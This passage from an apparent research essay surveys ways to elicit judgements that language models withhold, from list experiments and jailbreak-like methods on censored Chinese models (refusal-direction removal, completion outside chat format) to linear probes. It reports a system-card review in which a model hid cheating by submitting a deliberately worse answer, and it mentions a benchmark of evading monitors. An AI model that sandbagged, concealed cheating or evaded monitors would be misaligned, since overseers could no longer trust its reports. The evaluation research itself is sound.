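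Kour and colleagues count refusals as neutral in their main index. When they told models to reason before answering, GPT-4o's score on this index rose from 0.45 to 0.64, and the GPT models refused far less often. So reasoning may have made GPT-4o more willing to state a view without making the view stronger.

They also asked each model which side of a topic it favoured, again with "neutral" and "prefer not to answer" among the options. The models described themselves as more neutral than their answers to specific questions suggested, especially between progressive and conservative positions. This is a reason not to rely on a model's own description of its neutrality. However, the self-descriptions came from only one broad question per topic, and a person could also choose "neutral" between two broad labels while agreeing with most of what one side wants.

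### Neutral text and partisan structure

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for political structure inside a model that writes neutral text. Tam compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which has had post-training. A probe trained on the Instruct model's internal activity did well at separating Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress (an AUC of 0.935).

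Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", along with some on history, science and everyday matters like cooking a steak. The probe turned each version's internal activity into a partisan score. The base model's scores ran from −0.50 to 1.25, and the Instruct model's ran from −0.01 to 0.39, less than a quarter of that range. In the text itself, the base model continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation in the Foundation's own voice, whereas the Instruct model described the Foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

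Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the text. The main evidence is that when Tam pushed both versions' activity towards particular kinds of political rhetoric, the base model's text became partisan but the Instruct model's stayed balanced. "Cut" seems too strong, though, because earlier work that the paper builds on reversed the Instruct model's stance on some prompts by pushing its activity along the probe's own direction. Tam also warns that the base model's scores can't be read as Republican or Democratic, since the probe learned only from the Instruct model.

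Even if the structure is intact, it isn't necessarily an opinion. A model could tell the two parties' tweets apart without favoring either party, just as a political reporter can.

Many studies have found that language models lean left, but the model in Tam's study wrote balanced text for all 84 prompts. Tam's explanation is that most of those other studies forced a choice. A model that has to agree or disagree with "The government should regulate corporations more" can't say that there are arguments on both sides, so it falls back on a default, which may happen to be the answer the quiz counts as left-wing. This is plausible but untested, because Tam never asked the model a forced-choice question. One could test it by putting the same topics to the model in both formats, reversing half of the statements, and checking whether its forced answers follow its internal scores.

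The internal measure also had a format problem. Almost all of the Instruct model's scores fell on the Republican side. Tam traced about two-thirds of the average score to a constant that came from the congressional tweets. Most of the contribution from the model's features came from a single feature that responds to numbered lists and formal language, which Republicans happened to use more in those tweets.

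### Whether a forced answer reveals a judgement or creates one

Suppose a model declines to judge the chlorine plan, then answers "bad" when the evaluator no longer allows it to decline. It may have judged the plan to be bad from the start but not reported this because the first question allowed it to decline. Or it may have had no judgement until the format required one, just as people with no view on a tax proposal will still tick a box on a survey.

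Röttger and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that if a model takes sides only when forced to, the side it takes doesn't justify conclusions about the model. This is persuasive for claims with no agreed answer, such as "the rich are too highly taxed", but much less so for outcomes where the correct answer is known. A model that couldn't tell which of two matched plans was dangerous would pick the dangerous one half the time. If it picks correctly in 90 of 100 pairs, with the order randomised, being forced to choose can't explain its accuracy.

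The format could still have prompted the model to work them out. In that case, the model can recognise the danger, but it wasn't withholding anything when it declined to answer. So the objection that a neutral model has no opinion to reveal is a bigger problem for claims about its willingness to report a judgement than for claims about its ability to recognise danger.

A model can be trained to say it has no opinions, so that statement doesn't prove it has none. Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of only 0.04 between how models said they would behave and how they actually behaved. The models' estimates of harmful behaviour were also about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

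A better test is to change the question in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. Across ten near-identical wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 Political Compass statements. For instance, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Mistral contradicted itself on 14. An evaluator can learn very little about either model from those contradictory answers. But GPT-3.5 answered the other 39 statements consistently, and a model choosing at random between agreeing and disagreeing would give ten matching answers to only about one statement in 500. So GPT-3.5 wasn't choosing those answers at random, though it could have had a habit of agreeing with any statement it was given. The evaluator should therefore reverse the statements and reorder the options as well as rewording the question.

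Repeating an identical question is too easy a test. In Kour and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B was the most repeatable model, with a score of 0.99 out of 1 over five runs of each question. Yet it had the lowest score, 0.36, for leaning the same way across different questions on a topic. (The researchers caution that a model with a nuanced view would also score badly on this.)

Verdicts should also agree across formats, and GPT-3.5 and Mistral did badly on this. But every switch went from agreement in the quiz to disagreement in free text, so the format may have changed only how readily the models agreed, and not how they ranked the statements. The evaluator should therefore compare rankings as well as verdicts. If a model calls the chlorine plan "fine" when forced to give a verdict, but rates it as riskier than its harmless twin and picks it as the worse of the two, it can evidently tell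 them apart, and the evaluator should doubt the forced verdict.

A verdict that exists only because of the format also shouldn't predict what the model does later. To test this, an evaluator could force verdicts on fifty water plans, then start new conversations in which the model divides an inspection budget among the utilities, and check whether more of the money goes to utilities whose plans it called bad. Blandfort and Pawar cite some studies that found links between stated preferences and behaviour in particular settings, and others that found persistent gaps.

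The study's results show why the test needs a control. A model's behaviour had a correlation of 0.53 with the average behaviour of other models, but only 0.24 with its own predictions, even when it could read the exact test questions. A match between a model's verdicts and its later choices may therefore reflect something that most models share. On a contested question, the evaluator should check whether another model's verdicts predict the choices just as well. That would not be surprising for the chlorine plan, since both models can read about the cattle farm.

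### Survey methods for sensitive questions

People also avoid questions that might embarrass or incriminate them. One way survey researchers protect them is randomised response, which adds randomness to the answers so that no single answer exposes the person who gave it. *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen, 2019) traces the method to an article by Warner.

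Suppose each respondent spins a spinner that only they can see. It lands on "I have evaded tax" 70% of the time and on "I have never evaded tax" 30% of the time, and the respondent says whether the statement is true. If a share π of people have evaded tax, the share who answer "true" is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π). When 42% answer "true", π is (0.42 − 0.3)/0.4, or 30%. The researcher learns the rate without learning who evaded tax. However, according to *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024), Warner's design and many of its variants don't completely remove evasive answers, because people are reluctant to incriminate themselves falsely when the spinner requires it.

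A list experiment hides each person's answer in a count. People in one group see four ordinary statements and say how many they agree with, and people in another group see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. This works only if people count honestly and the added statement doesn't change how they answer the others. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) lists both kinds of failure, along with failure to assign the groups at random.

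Neither method gives a language model any real privacy. If the evaluator's program spins the spinner and puts the result in the prompt, the evaluator can decode every answer. If the model silently chooses a statement at random, nobody knows the odds, so the formula can't be used. With a list, the evaluator can ask about the ordinary statements in separate conversations and subtract that count from the total for the full list, which leaves the answer to the sensitive statement.

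The methods could still work for a different reason. Post-training may have taught the model to avoid certain sentences, such as "this plan will make people ill", without teaching it to avoid a number that implies the same thing. If so, asking for a count would reveal the model's judgement without disguising anything. If training has taught the model to avoid the conclusion in any form, the count will be as noncommittal as the direct answer.

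*Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides evidence that lists can draw out something more. Chupilkin told Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 that they were answering an academic survey and asked how many statements they agreed with. Two of the ordinary statements were true (the Earth revolves around the Sun, dolphins are mammals) and two were false (two plus two equals five, the Earth is flat). The sensitive statements were claims that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". Each model answered each list 100 times, with the statements in random order.

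All three models' counts rose when the list included mass surveillance. Claude's and Gemini's counts also rose for the other three sensitive statements, while GPT-5's stayed about the same. Asked directly for a yes or no, Claude approved of none of the four, and Gemini and GPT-5 approved only of surveillance. On a 0–100 scale, the models showed mild agreement with more of the statements, but only surveillance scored above 50, and only for Gemini and GPT-5. To check the method, Chupilkin added a false statement, that the Sun rises in the west, and no model's count changed.

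The results for Claude and Gemini don't show that the list hid the models' answers to the sensitive statement. Anyone who knows basic science will agree with exactly two of the ordinary statements, so a count of three reveals agreement with the sensitive one. Hiding that answer requires ordinary statements whose answers vary, which makes the estimate much less precise. If respondents agreed with each ordinary statement half the time, 100 answers per list would give a standard error of about 15 points, compared with 5 for a direct question.

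A harmless but debatable statement, such as "white lies can sometimes be justified", would also have been a better check than the false one. Adding the false statement shows that a longer list doesn't raise the count by itself, but a debatable statement still might. A model unsure whether to count a claim that something "can sometimes be justified" might include it in some runs even if it isn't hiding any approval.

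Blandfort and Pawar tried list experiments on six models and four sets of tests, including the one on forbidden tools, where direct questions had produced only denials. Their results count against the method. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with the models' behaviour (95% interval −0.09 to 0.10), although the list experiments used about half of the study's prediction calls. Models may have too little information about their own behaviour for any method to extract much, but on the forbidden tools, comparisons had recovered some information that direct questions missed. Neither study tried randomised response.

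An evaluator could test the method more fairly on the chlorine plan, because the right answer is known. One list would include the statement that people will fall ill if the plan goes ahead, and the evaluator would use that list with both the dangerous plan and its harmless version. If the model declines to judge either plan when asked directly, but its count is reliably higher for the dangerous one, the list has revealed a distinction that direct questioning did not. If the counts are equal, the model may be unable to tell the plans apart, or it may be avoiding the conclusion in this form too.

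## Recovering a conclusion that training has suppressed

If training has taught a model to avoid a conclusion in any form, changing the format of the question won't get the model to state that conclusion. To find out whether such a model recognises the danger in the chlorine plan, the evaluator has to change more than the question, such as the surrounding text or the model's weights.

### Models that were already censored

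Researchers often study concealment by training a model to keep a secret, as Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues did in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Because they know the secret, they can check whether they have recovered it, but concealment they trained into the model themselves may be easier to undo than concealment that arose in ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead used models that developers had already trained to conceal information. Several Chinese companies release models with public weights but train these models to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. On these topics the models refuse, deflect or state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge.

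GPT-5.2 wrote 80 test questions on each of 12 topics, and Qwen3-32B, one of the censored models, answered each five times. Another model scored the answers from 0 for falsehoods to 100 for accuracy, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, used ten to tune their methods and tested on the other 90. The test therefore favours questions that draw falsehoods over those that draw refusals. It may also include some that Qwen3-32B gets wrong through ignorance, because mistakes and lies both lower the score.

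The answer key came from GPT-4.1 mini, which discusses these topics freely. The researchers had it answer each question 20 times, split the answers into single facts, kept those that appeared at least three times and had Gemini 3 Flash check them. This produced over 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about the 2008 detention of the activist Liu Xiaobo, the facts include his role in drafting a manifesto called Charter 08 and its inspiration, Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3 Flash may share some mistakes, but a censored model that mentions Charter 77 is very unlikely to have guessed it.

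Each censored model answered every question ten times, and Gemini 3 Flash marked each fact as stated, omitted or contradicted. The researchers pooled the ten answers and counted a fact as recovered if more answers stated it than contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model, recovered 26% of the facts without any intervention, contradicted 44% and never mentioned 30%. The separate counts matter because a model can contradict fewer facts by saying less.

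Censorship of this kind persists in newer models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models complied with requests about political claims, including 50 well-documented claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of requests about these claims. For ten of the 19 models, the gap between the two rates was under 10 percentage points. The benchmark also distinguishes censorship by the company hosting a model from refusal by the model itself. When an outside filter blocks an answer, the result doesn't show how the model would have responded, so evaluators should run the weights themselves where they can.

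Suppression can vary within a topic too. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) tested whether a model with 8 billion parameters favoured true statements over false alternatives. The model strongly favoured the true statement that China's government sent troops against protesters in 1989. But it favoured a falsehood just as strongly over the true statement that mainland China censors discussion of the massacre. The paper labels the first item neutral and the second provocative. The two items state different facts, so the contrast doesn't show that wording alone made the difference.

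Counting refusals would miss much of this suppression. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes answers that endorse the official position, replace plain terms with euphemisms, or deflect. It compares six of them with Claude Opus 4.7's answers to the same images and prompts, which shows what the censored answers left out. But Claude Opus 4.7 was also the study's main judge, so any blind spot it has would affect both the comparison and the scores.

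### What each method recovered

The methods that Casademunt and colleagues compared need different kinds of access to the model. Anyone who can send a model text can instruct it to be honest or put examples of truthful answers earlier in the conversation. Completion outside the chat format requires an interface that accepts text without the markers that separate the user from the assistant. The model then continues a document instead of replying to a user, so behavior it learned in post-training for the assistant's replies may not carry over.

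The other methods require access to the model's weights. One steers the model using a pattern of activity associated with truthfulness. Another removes the "refusal direction", the pattern that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and triggers a refusal. A third, honesty fine-tuning, continues the model's training with examples of honest answers on unrelated subjects.

| Method | Access needed | Qwen3-32B: recovered | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
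|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Honesty instruction | System prompt | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Examples in context | Chat | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Completion outside the chat format | Plain-text interface | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Steering | Weights | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Refusal direction removed | Weights | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
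| Honesty fine-tuning | Weights | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |

Honesty fine-tuning raised the smaller model's share of recovered facts from 26% to 73%, well ahead of every other method. On Qwen3-32B it was one of the weakest methods, and four others scored within a point of each other. Their standard errors were two to three points, so the differences are too small to rank them. An evaluator with a new model should try several methods, because it isn't clear from these results which will work best.

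No method removed all the falsehoods. Even after fine-tuning, 37% of the smaller model's individual answers contradicted at least one fact, compared with 45% before. The remaining errors might come from suppression that fine-tuning didn't remove, gaps in the model's knowledge, or mistakes in the marking.

Telling the smaller model to be honest barely helped and raised its refusals from 18% to 35%. Removing the refusal direction cut its refusals to under 1%, but raised the share of its answers that contradicted a fact from 45% to 58%. A model that can no longer refuse may state the official account instead. The researchers expect that removing the refusal direction would have easily outperformed the other methods on questions that the models always refuse, so the ranking depends on how a model avoids the conclusion. They also used publicly available versions of the models, whose makers had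 lightly fine-tuned them to repair any damage, so part of the effect may come from the fine-tuning.

The examples in context were 16 general-knowledge questions that the model itself had answered correctly. Ordinary chat produced most of the gain, and 32 examples worked less well than 16, which suggests that the examples don't work mainly by setting a pattern of truthfulness. A long conversation seems to weaken the censorship whatever its topic. This helps an evaluator who wants the facts, but the method's success isn't evidence that the model has become more honest in general.

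In earlier research, asking a model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply exposed secrets that the model had been trained to keep. Here the method recovered 54% of the facts on Qwen3-32B and 18% on the smaller model, fewer than with no intervention. A technique that extracts secrets researchers installed evidently won't always work on concealment they didn't install.

The two best methods that don't need the weights also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1-0528 recovered 26% of the facts by default, 87% with completion outside the chat format and 92% with examples in context. In the same order, the figures were 41%, 92% and 87% for MiniMax-M2.5, and 40%, 81% and 67% for Qwen3.5-397B. These models censored more than Qwen3-32B by default but responded more strongly to elicitation, which suggests that their censorship is shallow.

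The researchers counted only facts that were politically sensitive and likely to be censored, so a method that made a model accept every accusation against the Chinese government would recover many of these facts and contradict few. The overall honesty score, on which these methods also did well, should penalise false accusations if the judge notices them. But the test has no equivalent of the harmless twin, such as a damaging but false rumour. An evaluator adapting the method should add such rumours and check whether the method makes the model endorse them too. Answer length also matters, because completion outside the chat format produced longer answers, which have room for more facts.

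### Asking a model to mark its own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could detect their own false answers. In one version, they pasted a question and answer into a new prompt, said that another model had written the answer, and asked whether it was accurate. In the other, they continued the original conversation and asked the model whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased. They also had GPT-4.1 mini check the same answers for comparison. The d′ column is calculated from the published rates, where a hit is a flagged false answer and a false alarm is a flagged truthful one.

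| Judge and question | False answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, told another model wrote the answer | 80.9% | 8.3% | 2.26 |
| Qwen3-32B, asked to confess | 77.6% | 27.0% | 1.37 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, marking Qwen3-32B | 89.8% | 6.1% | 2.82 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, told another model wrote the answer | 95.5% | 29.0% | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, asked to confess | 20.5% | 51.6% | −0.86 |
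| GPT-4.1 mini, marking Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.1% | 6.5% | 3.88 |

The study's most useful result for an evaluator is probably that models can usually recognise their own falsehoods about Xinjiang when these appear to be someone else's. Testing for this requires no access to weights, no training and no clever prompt. For the chlorine plan, the evaluator would copy the model's "I see no problem" into a new conversation, attribute it to another model and ask whether it is right. The evaluator would do the same with an identical answer about the harmless twin. If the model rejects the first answer and accepts the second, it can recognise the danger it had denied.

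Confession worked less well, and the smaller model admitted a fault more often after truthful answers (52%) than after false ones (21%). Reluctance to confess can't make d′ negative, so something was reversing the judgement. Training may have taught the model to treat the official account as correct when speaking for itself, so that it admitted fault for departing from that account. But the percentages imply only about 31 truthful answers, and several of them may have come from the same question. The reversal is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

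The two versions also differ in more than whose answer the model was judging. The first prompt asked whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive, while the second asked only about inaccuracy and bias. A model could therefore flag an evasive answer when it was presented as someone else's but truthfully deny that its own was inaccurate or biased. The confessions also needed a judge, GPT-5.2, which was wrongly told that the models had been asked about omissions. These differences may explain some of the gap.

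The answer's position in the conversation may matter more than its label, as in Khullar and colleagues' study of patches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a similar check on earlier models. Claude models scored transcripts that all came from the same weaker model, but were told that either Claude or a competitor had written them. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher scores to the transcripts attributed to Claude, but for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 the difference was under 0.2 points out of ten. Opening a new conversation is therefore probably more important than attributing the answer to another author.

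Casademunt and colleagues suggest that lie detection may be surprisingly easy, but their test left out the hardest cases. They counted an answer as truthful only if it stated over half of the facts and contradicted none, and as untruthful only if it scored poorly on both facts and overall honesty. They excluded the answers in between, though the results were similar when they included every answer. The smaller model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and false answers) was 83%, well below GPT-4.1 mini's 96%.

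A model might also flag a false answer without knowing the truth, because the answer sounds like propaganda. A forum post also titled *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 often went on to invent further examples of censored questions, each with an official answer and an unbiased one. Models that can imitate the official style can presumably recognise it. To rule out this explanation, an evaluator could write true and false answers in the same flat style and check whether the model still tells them apart. For the chlorine plan, the evaluator can avoid differences in style by using the same answer, "I see no problem", for both twins.

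### Revealing knowledge or teaching it

If a model gives the right answer only after fine-tuning, the improvement alone doesn't show whether the model already had the knowledge or learned it from the fine-tuning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the type of training doesn't show this either. Training on examples can teach behaviour that a model would never have produced on its own, and training with rewards may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

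Casademunt and colleagues' main control was to leave the censored topics out of the training data. The honesty examples cover matters such as coaching a student for a language test, and a model can't learn about Charter 08 from those. *Gradual Learning* (2024) proposes that fine-tuning can give a model facts that its training data don't contain, if the model can infer them from the data and what it already knows. This would seriously weaken the control if the data were close to the topic, for example if an evaluator trained a model on chemical spills and then tested it on chlorine. It seems unlikely to explain these results, because the honesty examples are so far from the censored topics.

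A second control tested whether the models were copying a Western model. The researchers used the censored models themselves to regenerate some of the training data, and these versions generally worked better than Claude's originals. However, the data behind the rise from 26% to 73% came from Qwen3-32B, not from the smaller model that they trained. Qwen3-32B is also censored and the data don't cover the censored topics, so it can't have passed on the facts, but it may have passed on its greater willingness to state them.

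The methods that leave the weights unchanged provide a separate check. Having the smaller model complete text outside the chat format raised its share from 26% to 61%, so it must already have held many of the facts. Only the further gain to 73% depends on the argument about training data.

Training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat examples unrelated to honesty, also made the models more truthful about censored topics. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced Alpaca's answers with DeepSeek-V3.2's answers to the same questions. The researchers suggest that the original answers may have led the models to adopt "non-Chinese values". That seems a better explanation than the idea that any further training wears away the censorship, because then the DeepSeek answers should have helped too. However, these comparisons used only the ten tuning questions, which are too few to settle it.

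These results suggest that fine-tuning can change which facts a model will state, even when the training data doesn't cover the topic or mention honesty. They don't show that the models learned facts about Tiananmen from Alpaca. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on honesty data should therefore also train a copy on ordinary chat, and preferably another on ordinary chat written by the model itself. The effect of the honesty data is only what remains after subtracting the effect of training on ordinary chat.

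Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model learns from fine-tuning. Before the model trains on each example, the evaluator records how surprising it finds the correct answer. The surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the answer, so a coin toss costs 1 bit. If ℓᵢ is the surprise at example *i*, *n* is the number of examples and L is the finished model's average surprise on new examples, then

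EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

The excess description length (EDL) is the total surprise a model accumulates during training beyond what the finished model would have had on the same examples. Suppose two models start by guessing whether water plans are dangerous, with 1 bit of surprise per example, and both end with an average of 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. The first guesses for ten examples and then reaches its final performance, so its EDL is 10 × 0.9, or 9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 1,000 × 0.45, or 450 bits. Their final accuracy may be identical, but the first probably only had to learn to report something it already recognised, while the second had to learn to recognise it.

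A small EDL can have causes other than hidden knowledge. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove a lot of uncertainty when a simple rule explains the data. If every dangerous plan in the training set has a long appendix, a model can learn that cue quickly without understanding contamination. Learning the expected answer format also produces rapid early improvement. The measure also depends on the training method, so the evaluator can compare 9 bits with 450 only if both models were trained in the same way. The paper develops the theory on toy models and doesn't give a threshold in bits between revealing knowledge and teaching it.

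Experiments on facts support the idea that the speed of learning indicates what a model already knows. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model to match medical terms with their code numbers. The model learned pairs faster and more accurately if it already partly knew them. An evaluator could compare how fast a model learns to report the dangers of water plans with how fast it learns something it certainly doesn't know, such as an invented set of codes.

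There is also evidence that training often hides knowledge without removing it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested methods designed to make models forget facts from pretraining while keeping their other abilities. For every method, a recovery attack restored at least 88% of the models' original accuracy. If training meant to delete facts usually fails, training that only discourages a model from stating them will probably leave most of them in place too. An evaluator still has to check whether a particular model has the knowledge, because it may never have learned it.

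### Comparing with a variant that lacks the refusal training

A developer can also give the test to a version of the same model that was not trained to refuse. Anthropic calls its version "helpful-only" because it has no safeguards against harmful requests. If the released model classifies half of the dangerous water plans as bad and the helpful-only version classifies 85% of them as bad, with few false alarms from either, the safeguards probably account for the difference. This comparison is much better than one with another company's model because both versions come from the same base model. But outside evaluators can rarely make this comparison, because developers don't usually share helpful-only versions.

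The Mythos Preview system card describes how Anthropic used this kind of variant when checking whether the model was sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. The review covered 1,000 test transcripts, 403 from the final model on non-biological tasks and 597 from the helpful-only variant on biological ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and other signs of holding back, and a researcher read its findings on the twenty highest-scoring transcripts.

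All twenty cases came from the final model, and all involved tasks related to AI research. The final model and the helpful-only variant did different tasks, so this doesn't show that removing the safeguards prevented sandbagging. Anthropic used the helpful-only variant to avoid underestimating the model's biological abilities, not to compare the versions item by item. Isolating the effect of the safeguards requires giving both versions the same items.

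The twenty cases also show that a low score is a poor sign of unwillingness. In four, the model found a way to cheat, rejected it on ethical grounds and submitted an answer that scored worse. In five, it said it was refusing only after it had submitted a good answer, so the refusal didn't lower its score. Anthropic counted only one case as possible sandbagging. In that case, the model had found the correct answers to a prediction task and could have scored almost perfectly, but chose a less accurate submission that would look less suspicious. Its written reasoning suggests that it wanted to hide the cheating rather than its ability.

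The review depended on signs that a grader could see in the transcripts, so it could have missed a model that gave a wrong answer without any unusual reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere in the card that some risk of sandbagging remains because it didn't fine-tune the model on the specific tasks.

Removing the safeguards doesn't always improve a score. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, the helpful-only variant did slightly worse than the production model. An evaluator who finds no improvement can't conclude that the released model was performing at its full ability, because the variant's different training may have reduced its own ability. Developers still find such variants useful, and Anthropic used one again in September 2026 to test whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns.

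A helpful-only variant may also keep the habit that the evaluator wants to remove. If a model learned to praise clients' plans because raters found praise helpful, removing the safeguards against harmful requests won't remove that habit, and the variant may be even more sycophantic. The evaluator needs a variant without the training that taught the model to avoid this particular conclusion, and the developer may not know which part of the training that was.

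The evaluator also can't assume that a base model is free of avoidance. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looked for signs of topic-linked censorship inside models that had only been pretrained. Politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group in Qwen2.5's base model, and ranked in the top 5% of groups in a DeepSeek base model. They didn't stand out in a comparison using Llama 2. The paper describes the Qwen behaviour as deliberately installed, but also says that the experiment can't establish intent. A simpler explanation is that the base models learned from Chinese websites that were already censored. In either case, a base model's silence about a censored topic might come from its pretraining data rather than from later training to withhold information.

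### From facts to judgements of value

Casademunt and colleagues tested facts, which an evaluator can check against records outside the model. Suppose a method gets a censored model to state that troops fired on protesters and that this was wrong. The evaluator can verify that troops fired, but the moral judgement might be the model's own or what it expects the speaker in the text to think. A model imitating an unbiased commentator has to know the details of Charter 08 to supply them, but it can produce a moral verdict for almost any character, whether or not it agrees.

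The Alpaca puzzle is also more serious for value judgements than for facts. Even if the chat data did move the models towards different values, the models had already learned the facts they then stated. A new value judgement could have come from the training itself, in which case the evaluator would have taught the model the conclusion they meant to uncover.

An evaluator can partly avoid this by recovering only the factual half of the judgement. Suppose the original model readily says that a dairy shouldn't make people ill to save a few thousand pounds, and an elicitation method gets it to say that the chlorine plan will make people ill. The value judgement comes from the unaltered model, on a topic it is permitted to discuss. This shows that the model has both parts of the judgement, but not that it combined them when it approved the plan.

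If the evaluator needs the model's overall verdict, they can use the harmless twins to check what the method changed. A method that only makes the model more critical will lower its criterion and leave d′ much the same. If the model starts to condemn the dangerous plans but still accepts their twins, the method has either brought out a real distinction or taught the model one. The conclusion is stronger if two very different methods, such as examples in context and honesty fine-tuning, lead the model to condemn the same plans.

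These checks need an answer key, which contested questions lack, and two methods may agree only because both lead the model to imitate the same kind of speaker. If a model gives a verdict only after these methods are applied, for example on whether a government should put public order before free speech, that verdict is weak evidence of what the model would have said without the original training.

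## Reading the assessment from reasoning and internal activity

Elicitation can change the judgement that the evaluator wants to uncover. An evaluator who has the model's weights can instead let it answer "I see no problem" to the chlorine plan, then examine its internal activity for signs that it had distinguished the plan from its harmless counterpart. An evaluator without the weights can still read the model's chain of thought if the developer shows it.

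### Training a probe

A language model processes a prompt in layers, often several dozen of them. In each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, typically a few thousand, and each list can draw on all the earlier tokens. A linear probe multiplies every number in one of these lists by a weight and adds up the results. If h is the list, w the weights and b a constant, the probe's estimate that a plan is dangerous is

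P(dangerous) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The evaluator records h for a few hundred plans from the answer key, usually at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. A standard fitting procedure then finds the weights that best match the labels, without changing the model itself.

A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels on only hundreds of plans, so only its score on new plans counts. The new plans should also differ from the old ones in more than their details. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested whether small models could tell valid logical conclusions from invalid ones. They used 30 forms of argument, each written out on 20 subjects, and trained each probe on 29 forms before testing it on the one left out. On Qwen3-0.6B, the probes reached an AUC of 0.96.

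Much of that success didn't depend on the premises. When the researchers removed them and left only the conclusion, probes still scored 0.82, perhaps because inserting a "not" often makes a sentence sound less plausible. The clearest evidence that the model compared the conclusion with the premises came from invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid ones but swapped who did what. On these, the probes scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

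An evaluator can build the same control into the chlorine plans. In one version, the town drinks from the reservoir and the farm uses a neighbouring town's supply. In the other, the farm drinks from the reservoir and the town uses the neighbouring town's supply. Both versions use the same words, but only the first puts people at risk.

To control for topic, the evaluator can train the probe on dairy plans and test it on water plans. This also means the probe is trained without any labels about water. If the probe works on the water plans, the model represents something common to both dangers. If it fails, the model may still distinguish the water plans in some other way. Laubrock, who studied whether models can tell human writing from AI writing, trained probes on newspaper articles and applied them to chat messages. In the Gemma 3 models, these probes ranked the messages the wrong way round,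 with a d′ of about −0.5, although probes trained on chat messages worked well.

The evaluator should also compare the probe with a classifier that has no access to the model. Laubrock's probes separated human from AI chat messages with a median d′ of 1.35, but a simple word-frequency classifier reached 1.73. A probe that does no better than word counts may only be detecting information that anyone could get from the text.

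### Present, used or withheld

If a probe passes these checks and separates dangerous water plans from harmless ones 95% of the time, the model contains information that distinguishes them, but it may not use that information. To test whether it does, the evaluator has to change the internal activity and watch the output. The evaluator can do this by steering or by activation patching, which replaces part of the activity in one run with activity recorded in another, such as the run on the harmless twin. If the model then gives a different verdict, the replaced activity affected the verdict.

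If a model calls both twins fine, its verdicts don't differ, so the evaluator has to watch another output, such as whether the model schedules a boil-water notice when it fills in the utility's calendar. The evaluator also has to check that patterns of the same size in random directions affect that output less than the pattern being tested, because any large enough disturbance can change an answer.

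To claim that the model withholds its judgement, the evaluator also has to show that the information would normally reach the answer and that something about the topic or setting stops it. A probe alone can't show this, because its result doesn't distinguish information the model suppresses from information it never uses. The evaluator can test for this by comparing topics. If the probe separates plans by outcome equally well for dairy and water, but the model's answers do so only for dairy, something specific to water is interfering, though it may not be reluctance.

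### Harmful requests that a model accepts

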